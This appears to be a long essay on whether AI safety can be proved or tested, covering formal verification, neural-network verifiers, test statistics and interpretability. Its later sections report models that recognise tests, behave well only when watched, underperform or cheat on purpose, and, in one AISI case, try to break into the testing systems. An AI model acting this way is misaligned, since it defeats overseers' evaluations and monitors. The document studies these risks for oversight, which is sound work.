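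The Linux operating system has worked like this for years. Its kernel, the core that controls the whole machine, can load small programs from users through a system called eBPF (Gbadamosi, Leonardi and colleagues, 2024, *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel*). A bad program in the kernel could crash the computer or read other people's data, so every program must first pass a checker. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page, the checker first rejects programs with loops or with instructions that can never run, then follows every possible path from the first instruction, tracking what each storage slot contains. For instance, if a program adds two memory addresses, the checker treats the result as a plain number from then on, because the sum is not a valid address.

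Later versions accept loops with a fixed maximum number of passes, but the checker has to work through the passes. In an example from eBPF Docs, a loop of 20 instructions that runs up to 100 times counts as a few thousand instructions towards a complexity limit. That limit is one million, according to *Did you know? eBPF program size limit* (2023), and programs from ordinary users may have no more than 4,096 instructions. The checker is therefore likely to reject a harmless loop that counts to ten million. The developers of Cilium, a large project built on eBPF, regularly adjust their code to satisfy the checker.

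If the checker cannot confirm that a program is safe, the program does not run, and its author has to rewrite it. This is tolerable because most eBPF programs are small and rewriting one takes some programming time. Pérez-Acle's figures suggest that a crude list rejects a larger share of safe systems as systems grow. In an exhaustive survey of tiny machines, a list that admitted only machines without any forbidden operation let through 71.9% of the safe ones with three states and 47.3% of those with five. Better lists would admit more of the safe machines, but someone has to invent them.

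The eBPF checker rejects any program it cannot prove safe. The same approach could work for code that an AI agent writes, since the agent can try again after a rejection. It is much harder to apply to the AI model itself, because the eBPF checker enforces precise rules about memory and running time, and nobody has a comparable rule for "harmless". Approving no models would be safe, but it would not help a regulator who has to approve some.

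### Trusted systems and systems that rewrite themselves

Some recent papers derive further impossibilities from the same proofs, using definitions that need a close look. *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) at once. In the paper's terms, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is trusted if people assume it is safe. It is an AGI if it has at least some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

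In their simplest proof, a program queries the AI system about whether the program itself always stops. The program loops forever if the answer is yes and stops at once otherwise. A system that never makes false claims cannot answer yes, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops, but the system cannot give that answer. Humans can therefore solve a problem that the system cannot, so by definition it is not an AGI.

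The proof is valid, but it shows less than the title suggests. A system that truthfully explains how to make a poison could still count as "safe" under the paper's definition, and a single failure on a puzzle about itself disqualifies a system as an AGI. People would fail a similar test. If a program takes Alice's prediction of whether it will stop and then does the opposite, she cannot predict it correctly, although Bob, watching her, can. Her failure doesn't show that she lacks general intelligence. Panigrahy and Sharan say that they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that real deployments may rely on looser definitions. For a regulator who uses an AI system to check programs, their result is a reason to accept "don't know" as an answer, because a checker that never gives it will sometimes be wrong.

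Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, shares Haider's concern about machines that design their own successors. A system may rewrite its code after it has been verified. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, for certain rules of self-modification, no algorithm can determine for every system whether such a rewrite preserves its status as safe or unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita then infers that no algorithm can tell whether a system known to be safe will remain safe after its next rewrite, and that only "narrow" systems, which have stopped changing, can have a lasting certificate.

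The inference fails on the paper's own example, in which a program is safe if it produces an output for every input. The rewrite turns a program into one that produces no output for any input except possibly 0. This makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know that a program is safe, we also know that it will be unsafe after the rewrite. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program is safe in this sense to begin with, but that already follows from Rice's theorem.

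No algorithm can judge in advance whether every program that replaces itself will remain safe. A harmless program might, for example, contain a puzzle and replace itself with a program that solves the puzzle and then does harm. But a developer could allow a system to install a new version only if it supplies a proof that the version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and notes that the system would have to forgo some safe improvements because their proofs are too complex.

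The paper's definition of generality is also very demanding. A system is general only while it keeps modifying itself without restriction, so a model frozen before release would be narrow, however many jobs it could do. The result does not rule out a lasting certificate for a frozen model, but it does support a rule that a certificate lapses when the system changes, unless someone has shown that the change preserves what the certificate covers.

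### What a policymaker may infer

Even with better tools, no agency could fully comply with a law that required it to approve every safe AI system and refuse every unsafe one, with no limit on what the systems may compute. Legislators therefore have to decide which mistakes they prefer, and the theorems don't settle that choice. If the agency approves only what it can check, it will turn away developers whose systems are safe but uncheckable. If it approves whatever passes its tests, it will approve some unsafe systems, and someone has to be ready to catch them.

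Policymakers cannot conclude from computability theory that a proof about a particular system is impossible. The effort such a proof would take and the lack of a specification are separate obstacles that the theory does not address. Anyone who opposes building such systems at all, as the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy does, also needs premises about how likely a disaster is and how bad it would be.

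The theorems also do not show that institutions can succeed where algorithms fail. They apply to every fixed procedure for predicting what programs will do, including a committee that follows written rules. It is unclear whether they cover experts who use their judgement, but nobody has shown that such experts can predict the behaviour of arbitrary programs better than algorithms can.

Institutions have an advantage when they can intervene, because intervention requires less foresight. The gatekeeper in Pérez-Acle's model has to decide beforehand whether a program will ever open the safe, whereas a guard next to the safe only has to recognise the attempt and stop it in time.

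## Attempts to prove AI systems safe

The theorems about programs in general don't rule out proofs about one particular system, and some well-known AI researchers want developers to attempt them. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that above some level of risk, developers should have to show a quantitative guarantee of safety before they release a system. Their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, as well as Wing and Seshia, who had both written about how hard such proofs are. Nobody can currently prove that an advanced AI system is safe, but if these researchers are right, better tools may make it possible.

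### World model, specification and verifier

The proposal has three parts: a world model of the AI's surroundings, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not.

The verifier can also check each output before it takes effect. The AI can then remain a black box, because a proof that a plan is safe holds regardless of how the plan was produced. This avoids much of the difficulty of reasoning about a neural network, though it makes the world model more important.

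Safety guarantees vary in strength. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Improvised tests are at level 1 and automated attacks on the system are at level 4. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. They think strong guarantees begin at level 8. They grade world models on a separate scale, which runs from having no world model, through causal models that human experts have fully audited, to specifications that hold in every possible world.

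Dalrymple and colleagues give two answers to the objection that the world is too complicated to model. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. For example, it need not predict what a person will do if the proof covers everything the person might do. The second is that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. I find the second answer weaker, because an AI needs to understand only one vulnerable substation to black out a city, whereas a proof that it cannot do so needs a model of every substation.

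### A controller for a power grid

*Safeguarded AI*, by the British public funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency), lists balancing an electricity grid as one use for this approach. A much simplified grid shows how the approach's parts fit together.

The frequency of a European grid should stay close to 50 hertz. It falls when customers draw more power than the generators supply, and rises when they draw less. Once a second, a neural network takes the deviation d from 50 hertz as input and outputs a correction f(d), while customers and the weather change the frequency by an unpredictable amount w.

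- World model: next d = d + f(d) + w, where w is between −0.1 and 0.1
- Specification: d always stays between −0.5 and 0.5

The verifier has to show that d + f(d) lies between −0.4 and 0.4 for every d between −0.5 and 0.5. If it does, a frequency within the limits will still be within them a second later, whatever w is, and so it will stay there indefinitely. The proof about the lift worked the same way.

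Suppose a large power station fails and w is −0.4. The world model was wrong, so the proof no longer applies. Dalrymple and colleagues would include this possibility in the guarantee. If the model fails with probability at most ε in each period, the specification holds for n periods with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million per hour, the guarantee for a year (8,760 hours) is about 99.1%, and if ε is one in ten thousand, it is about 42%. The engineers would have to estimate ε from records of past disturbances, so the guarantee depends on statistics as well as on the proof.

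They can also prepare for the failure. A monitor compares the frequency with the model's predictions, and if w leaves its range, a simpler backup controller takes over and disconnects some customers. The backup needs its own proof, based on weaker assumptions.

A real grid has far too many variables for the safe region to be a simple interval, so engineers can look for a certificate, a function V that assigns a number to every state of the grid. V must be at most some value c in all starting states and above c in all unsafe ones, and no step may take the grid from a state where V is at most c to one where it is above c. In the simplified grid, V is the size of d and c is 0.5. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan for ARIA's programme, Ammann proposes training neural networks to find such functions, because checking a certificate is much easier than finding one.

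Two of the co-authors, the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, had made bolder claims in a 2023 paper that called provably safe systems "the only path to controllable AGI". According to Dalrymple and colleagues, the pair want proofs that start from the hardware. Sensors, memory and processors would come with physics-based proofs that they work as specified and reveal tampering, and larger systems would build on these. World models would be based on the laws of physics. The pair's nearer-term goals include DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens and AI chips that provably work only in a permitted place.

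They would also replace some neural networks with ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a tool that analyzed a network trained to add numbers and wrote a Python program that does the same. His team then proved in Dafny, a language for verified programs, that the program adds all numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example. Unlike most of what a chatbot does, addition has an exact definition. Tegmark would still make quantitative safety bounds a legal condition for building AGI.

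### What researchers can prove about neural networks

Existing tools can check, as in the grid example, whether a network's output stays within a band for a whole range of inputs. Their developers compete each year at VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and the tool must either prove the property or find an input that violates it. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track (94%), proving the property in 1,982 and refuting it in 1,182.

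| What the network does | Parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys set rules over ranges of five flight measurements |
| Predicts settings for a power grid | 4,000 to 680,000 | Small changes in demand do not push flows or voltages far beyond their limits |
| Classifies sentences for a chatbot's safety filter | 4,000 | All points in a box around a sentence get the right label |
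| Classifies small images, using a transformer | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives a change of 1/255 in every pixel |
| Classifies photographs (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label survives small changes to chosen pixels |

Most of these properties are local, so a proof that a small change to one photograph of a stop sign will not alter its label does not cover other photographs. The networks are also small by current standards. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16. The transformers in the table belong to the same family as today's chatbots, but they were cut down to two or three layers for the task and label only about 60% of images correctly.

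The sentence filter sounds closest to what a chatbot regulator would want. A much larger language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the small network labels the list. The proof covers every list inside a box that contains known paraphrases of the sentence. Nobody has proved that a new paraphrase would fall inside the box, because that depends on the larger model. The filter accounts for 1,080 of the tasks, almost a third of the main track, so the winner's 94% is a poor guide to how close anyone is to verifying a chatbot.

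Training networks to be easier to verify makes them less accurate. Kaulen trained image classifiers this way. When the label had to stay the same for changes of up to 2/255 per pixel, one network classified 83.5% of test images correctly, and the verifier α,β-CROWN could certify 66.0%. For changes of up to 8/255, a network of the same design classified 57.2% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could certify 35.5%.

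The tools themselves have bugs. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and the winner gave one such answer. Ladner and colleagues want every tool to eventually produce a proof that another program can check. Vibecheck, which came second, had no recorded errors and settled 3,108 tasks. Its two developers had Anthropic's Claude write it in two months.

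### Why exact verification is hard

Many common networks consist of units called ReLUs. Each ReLU computes a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is negative, the ReLU is "off" and outputs 0. Otherwise it is "on" and outputs the sum. For any fixed combination of on and off units, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But n units have 2^n combinations, and the aircraft networks have 300 units each, which gives far too many combinations for a tool to try them all.

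No known shortcut works for every network, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. ReLU networks can encode a family of logic puzzles called 3-SAT. Each puzzle has true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "x₁ or x₂ or not x₃", and the task is to determine whether any assignment of values satisfies them all.

We represent true as 1 and false as 0. The unit max(0, x₃ − x₁ − x₂) outputs 1 if the condition above fails and 0 if it holds. We build one such unit for each condition and add up the outputs. Inputs between 0 and 1 could make this sum zero without solving the puzzle, so we also add x − max(0, 2x − 1) for each variable x, which is zero when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The total is then zero exactly when the inputs solve the puzzle, so proving that the total is never zero means proving that the puzzle has no solution.

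Finding a counterexample for a ReLU network is NP-complete, since it is at least as hard as 3-SAT, another NP-complete problem, and a proposed counterexample can be checked quickly by running the network. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-complete problem would also solve thousands of other problems quickly, but nobody has found one. Proving that no counterexample exists is the complementary problem, which is coNP-complete. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems because the organisers know the right answers and can use them to catch faulty tools.

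Verifiers can often avoid checking the enormous number of combinations. Suppose a unit computes max(0, 2x − 0.5) and x lies between 0.4 and 0.5. Then 2x − 0.5 lies between 0.3 and 0.5, so the unit is always on and the verifier can ignore the case where it is off. The best verifiers calculate limits like these for the whole network and split the problem into cases only where a unit could be on or off.

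### Whether capability puts proof out of reach

Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from results of this kind. Yao argues that more capable systems can do more damage, so society will demand error rates ever closer to zero, but the work needed to verify a system grows exponentially with its "expressiveness", the range of behaviours it can represent. Yao concludes that people must limit what AI can do, accept risks they cannot verify, or find an approach to safety that does not depend on verification.

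Yao's proof that the tolerable error rate falls to zero requires the possible damage to grow without limit, but the definitions say only that damage increases with capability. Yao measures society's tolerance by a rule that F × N^α may not exceed a constant k, where F is the frequency of an accident and N is the number of deaths. Because N cannot exceed the world's population of about eight billion, the tolerable frequency is tiny but still above zero. That limit could be too strict for any verifier to meet, but showing this would require actual numbers.

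The claim about the difficulty of verification concerns the hardest systems at each level of expressiveness. A developer has to verify only one system and can design it to be easier to verify. More capable systems are also not always harder to verify. A sorting program handles infinitely many lists and has a short proof of correctness, whereas a small network built from a 3-SAT puzzle does nothing useful and may be very hard to check. Young reports in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified forms of self-verification are NP-complete, but this result also concerns the hardest cases and does not rule out verifying a particular system designed for the purpose.

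Yao also proves that safe policies make up a vanishingly small fraction of all possible ones. This doesn't show that safe policies are hard to develop, because developers don't pick policies at random. Students write working lift controllers for homework, even though almost no random string of characters is one.

Yao's worry is more convincing as a description of how companies build AI now. They train systems to perform well, not to be easy to verify, and the work of verifying even toy networks has risen steeply with size. The obstacle is as much commercial as mathematical, because a company could change its methods if it were willing to accept lower accuracy and speed.

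### The dispute over modelling the world

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that even a perfect verifier would be of limited use, because proofs are about symbols and nobody has an adequate symbolic model of the things people most fear from AI. His main example is the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to rule out internal faults in the landing software. By one estimate, software accounts for about a fifth of the risk in Mars missions, so most of the risk would remain even if the code were flawless.

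Biology is much harder to model than a spacecraft. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that an AI could verify, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use stays below a set limit. Dickson replies that predicting what a new virus does to a person would mean simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Simulating a human body would also require data about its starting state, and a research team at Google needed 1.4 petabytes to map about a millionth of a human brain.

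Other harms have no agreed definition to put in the specification. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it out of context, and Dickson asks whether a verifier should count that as misinformation. He also points out that today's drones and DNA synthesisers come with no proof of safe behaviour. Such proofs would be worth a lot of money, so if they were practical, somebody would probably be selling them.

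Omohundro replied that proofs are rare because they take so much effort, and that AI would soon reduce it. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems at a PhD level by 2026. He also thought that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter, and that engineers have sound models for designing with them. Most importantly, he argued that nobody has to verify existing systems, because engineers can design new ones that are feasible to prove things about.

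His forecast about theorem proving has held up well. His appeal to physics is less persuasive, because knowing the laws of physics does not make it feasible to calculate what a virus will do to a lung. The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* compares the advances in biology that such proofs require to a thousand years of progress.

A commenter on Dickson's post objected that Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed something narrower, such as a synthesiser that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens. A synthesiser that checks each order against a list of known dangerous sequences needs no model of the human body, and proving that it always refuses a match looks feasible. But the list will not contain a pathogen that an AI has just invented.

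This exchange shows that proof is most promising for establishing that a program will resist attack. That is far easier to specify than that the program will never harm anything else, which would require describing everything outside the program. When another commenter asked Omohundro whether he could prove that a system like the human brain would always act safely, he answered that his aim was to protect infrastructure against AI attacks. Proofs that infrastructure can resist such attacks could be very valuable, but they do not show that the AI is safe.

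### ARIA changes its programme

ARIA has moved in the same direction. It committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme directed by Dalrymple. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries behind a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs against a specification. ARIA hoped that success would build a consensus that powerful AI should be released only behind such a gatekeeper. The plan set aside £18 million to train specialised AI to help build the models and proofs.

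In November 2025 the agency cancelled the specialised training. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would soon have many of the necessary skills anyway. He had come to think the agency would probably not have chosen any of the applicants. The agency redirected the money to open-source tools for modelling and proof.

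ARIA then dropped a planned round of industrial demonstrations in favour of cybersecurity. It had hypothesised that high-risk AI might not be made openly available, and says that progress has disproved this. A gatekeeper offers no protection against people who run an openly available model without one. Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, wrote in the May 2026 plan that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would try to make society more resilient instead. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control. These systems once communicated over dedicated wires but now use the internet.

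ARIA changed course because AI became useful for writing proofs sooner than the agency had planned and because governments did not agree to require proofs before release, not because proofs had failed. The new programme may reduce the damage an unsafe AI can do, but it postpones the question of how to prove the AI itself safe.

### When AI writes the proofs

Anthropic's work on 123 software libraries suggests how easy proofs about ordinary code may become to produce. Benchmark results have been more uneven. The largest set of verified-coding problems has more than 12,000, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026). *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that, in early tests on this set, GPT-5 solved 30.9% of the problems in Verus and 17.9% in Lean, and all the tested models together solved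 82.2% in Dafny, which automates more of the proof. GPT-5 is now an old model, so these figures are best treated as a baseline.

Even a high score may mean little, because a program can pass the checker when nobody has stated what it should do. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) repeated an earlier team's method for writing verified code with Claude Opus 4.7. On a standard set of short programming problems, the checker, Dafny, accepted 99.1% of the programs. Of those, 94.7% contained no statement of what the result should be. Dafny had confirmed that these programs would finish and break no basic rules, but not that they gave the right answer.

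Only 1.9% of the accepted programs referred to a definition in a separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues warn against reading too much into that number, since a program can state a meaningful requirement within its own code, and a separate definition can be worthless. In one of their examples, a program should return the largest number in a list, but the specification requires only that the result be at least 0. A program that always returns 0 therefore passes, even for the list 5, 3, 7.

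They then tested their own system, which rejects any program that does not refer to the specification. On two sets of problems in the language Rust, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs still failed tests that the system had not been given. If the checker, the translation into Rust and the tests were sound, the specifications for those programs were incomplete. A stronger prover would not have helped, because the proofs were valid.

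The glossary of *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of research priorities that more than 100 conference participants helped draw up, distinguishes "did I build the system right?" from "did I build the right system?" AI is rapidly getting better at answering the first question. As that happens, Ammann writes, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people will have to examine carefully.

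Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could also help with specifications by criticising a draft or finding cases where two drafts disagree. But if one model misreads a request and writes both the specification and the program, the two may agree perfectly and both be wrong. Someone who knows what the request was for has to decide which result is right where the drafts differ.

A buyer or regulator also has to know that a proof applies to the system in use. Dickson notes that a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot tell whether the company is running the version it verified. Ammann lists this among the programme's unsolved problems. Cryptography may provide part of the answer, but for now, checking which version is running would require inspectors with access to the company's machines.

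Some choices in a specification are not technical. Dalrymple and colleagues want the public to deliberate about acceptable risks, and think written specifications would make this easier because outsiders could read and dispute them. In the grid example, engineers can prove that the frequency stays within half a hertz of its target, but someone still has to decide whose electricity the backup controller cuts off first.

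## What testing can establish instead of proof

Developers who cannot prove that a system is safe run it many times and look for failures. Unlike a proof, a test runs the system itself, so it can reveal faults that the proof's assumptions excluded, such as a stuck lift door.

The second step of the argument for institutions is that testing cannot give the same confidence as a proof. For failures that occur at random, one can calculate how much confidence a given number of tests provides.

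### What a clean record is worth

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and one use has no effect on the next. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is one in 10,000, the chance of 10,000 clean trials is about 37%, so a clean record of that length would not be very surprising.

To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, we can ask which p would make the record only 5% likely:

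(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−np). So np is about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, and p is about 3/n. After n clean trials, the failure rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence.

After 10,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people then use the system a million times a day, that limit still allows up to 300 failures a day. The true number may be zero, but the tests cannot show that. Lowering the limit to one failure a day takes three million trials without a failure, and one a year takes about 1.1 billion.

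A developer can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once, so three million trials are feasible. Judging the answers is harder, because at a minute each it would take one person about 25 working years. Developers therefore often use a second AI model as the judge. If the judge detects only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n.

Aircraft makers had this problem long before AI developers did. A common requirement for airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. A system that only just met it would run for about 114,000 years on average before its first failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) uses an example ten times stricter, with a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for a single failure would then take an average of 1.14 million years on one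 machine, or 114 years on 10,000 machines.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that can be tested much faster than they are used. If a system receives one input a month and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. A rarely used model that answers short questions might qualify. An AI agent that works on each task for a day would not, unless the developer paid to run an enormous number of copies at once.

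Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, ask what a failure-free past says about the future. Suppose a program has run for t₀ hours without failing, and nobody has any other reason to think it reliable. They calculate the chance that it will run for another t hours as

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one and a 10% chance of running another 9,000. Anyone more confident than this needs a reason from outside the test, such as knowledge of the design. The American telephone switches that McCarthy cited against Parnas illustrate the danger of overconfidence. According to Littlewood and Strigini, they reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

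When a test reveals a fault, the developer can repair it, but each repair tends to help less than the last because the faults that cause the most failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a military command system that, by its 40th failure, engineers had tested for 22 times as long as they could expect it to run before failing again. By the 130th failure, the ratio was 70. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out requires more testing.

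### Where the arithmetic breaks down for AI

The 3/n limit holds only if the trials resemble real use. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system may crash often at one site and rarely at another. People ask chatbots about medical worries, homework and legal disputes, and no developer has a random sample of what they will ask next year. Records of real use, such as Waymo's for its driverless cars, avoid this problem, but they exist only after release.

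The arithmetic also depends on failures being accidental. Suppose that one prompt in a billion gets a model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Random testing would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it can reuse and share it, so the failure rate in real use depends on what attackers do.

Trials of an AI model are often not independent either. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When they had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, those five models averaged 86%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92%.

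If errors were random, a model with GPT-6.2 Astra's single-try accuracy would answer a question correctly on all 16 tries only about 70% of the time. GPT-6.2 Astra did better because its errors were concentrated in a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. A tester therefore learns less from 16 tries at one question than from one try at each of 16 questions.

A model that answers one question correctly may also fail a very similar one. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three variants together produced 11 wrong answers in 324 attempts, so a tester who had tried only those would have had little warning of the failure. A bridge that holds a heavy lorry will hold a car, but Littlewood and Strigini observe that software has no such continuity.

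Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so these percentages are not failure rates for everyday use. The percentages also do not show that people are more reliable. Human volunteers answered 91% of the original questions correctly, even after the researchers had removed those that too many people failed.

The models also change quickly. Of the 18 models, 16 came out after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting questions in July 2026. By the time they published their results in November, Google had withdrawn a model they had used to select questions and was sending requests for it to its successor. A customer who had tested the old model would have had clean test results for a model that no longer handled their requests.

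### Models that recognise tests

Car makers have programmed engines to run cleanly only during emissions tests. An AI model could learn to do something similar without anyone intending it, if it can tell when someone is testing it.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a study by LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The researchers collected 413 records of tests and 333 of real use, and asked each model to say which was which. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three company families, the newest model scored highest.

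A model that can recognise a test when asked may not behave differently during one. The clearest evidence that recognition can affect behaviour comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, described in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). The model took the harmful action in none of 100 scenarios designed to tempt it, but in more than 80% of them it said it suspected a test. Anthropic's researchers then altered its internal activity to suppress this suspicion. Some alterations led it to take the harmful action in up to 8% or 9% of cases, though the rate was between 0% and 5% in most settings. Random alterations had no such effect.

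By the 3/n rule, 100 trials without a failure should have put the failure rate below 3%, so the highest rates were well above that limit. However, an artificially altered model may not behave like a model in ordinary use either. Anthropic thinks recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even the worst altered version failed no more often than the model's predecessor, at about 11%.

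Other researchers have found smaller effects. Knecht and colleagues found that models behaved much the same when they said they were being tested as when they didn't, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models by Sheshadri and colleagues, in which only five showed a gap of more than 1% in how readily they complied with requests in the two kinds of setting. The problem therefore varies between models, and a tester has to measure it for each one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to say whether a leading model was misaligned because the model had too often mentioned that it was being tested.

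A model that recognises a test can also look worse than it is. Li and colleagues point out that a model may misbehave in a simulation because it has worked out that nobody can get hurt. It may also deliberately underperform or cheat in tests of ability. AISI once set a model a hacking task that was impossible because of a mistake in the set-up. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, and set off a security alert. It did no damage. A score from such a test would be weak evidence of the model's ability to do the task honestly.

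### Two models with the same test record

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a test record cannot show whether a developer has built a model with no hidden aim or one that has a hidden aim but behaves well whenever it might be under test, because both would leave the same record.

Suppose that before testing, a developer thinks there is a 90% chance that a model has no hidden aim, a 9% chance that it has one and reveals it in one test out of every 1,000, and a 1% chance that it has one and never reveals it in a test. The model then passes 10,000 tests. A model that reveals a hidden aim in one test out of 1,000 would pass them all only about one time in 22,000, so the developer can practically rule out that possibility. The other two kinds of model would always pass, so the odds between them are still 90 to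 1. The probability of a hidden aim has fallen from 10% to 1.1%, and more tests of this kind can't reduce it further.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) proves a general version of this result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. He also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to follow the rules whenever a prompt openly signalled a test. The model then followed them perfectly on such prompts, but behaved differently when prompts signalled a test only indirectly. This shows that ordinary training methods can produce such a model, but not how often one arises unintentionally.

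The argument is strongest when a model recognises every test, and the models in Li and colleagues' study were far from doing so. If a model mistook 1% of tests for real use and misbehaved each time, 10,000 tests would catch it about 100 times. It could avoid this by misbehaving only when it was almost certain that nobody was testing it, but then it would also behave well in most real use. That is reassuring if serious harm takes many separate acts, but much less so if one act is enough.

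Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a model has a certain ability, or for bounding its bias or its sensitivity to small changes in the input. They object when regulators accept the same tests as evidence that a model has no hidden aim. The second step of the argument for institutions is therefore right about very rare or concealed failures, but the lack of a proof matters much less for common failures that a tester can recognise.

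### Looking inside the model

Two models that behave alike in every test may still work differently inside. As a network processes a prompt, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these numbers and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Researchers choose the weights using examples they have already labelled, for instance as honest or deceptive.

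Seth and Sankarapu cite probes that caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while raising a false alarm on 1% of honest ones. Suppose a model gives a million answers a day and ten of them are deceptive. Such a probe would catch nine or ten of these and raise about 10,000 false alarms. Investigators could use the alarms to decide where to look, but not as proof of deception.

Probes can also miss things for reasons their makers did not foresee. Henry mentions a part of BERT, an early language model, that seemed to represent a single concept until researchers tested it on a different set of texts. He also cites Bailey and colleagues, who reduced a probe's detection rate to zero, though they needed either access to the probe or control over the model's training.

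*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer method that translates a model's activations into ordinary language. One copy of the model describes the activations in words, a second copy tries to reconstruct them from the description, and training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. When Anthropic used this method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases in which the model had taken a situation for a test without saying so, which a tester reading only the model's answers would have missed. Because the training does not directly reward true descriptions, the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

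Some researchers once hoped to explain a whole network in this way. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026) describes a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He writes that the team used to aim mainly to understand networks fully but now favours research likely to help safety work within 18 months. He considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

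Lindsey also explains why such monitors are becoming more necessary. Testers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

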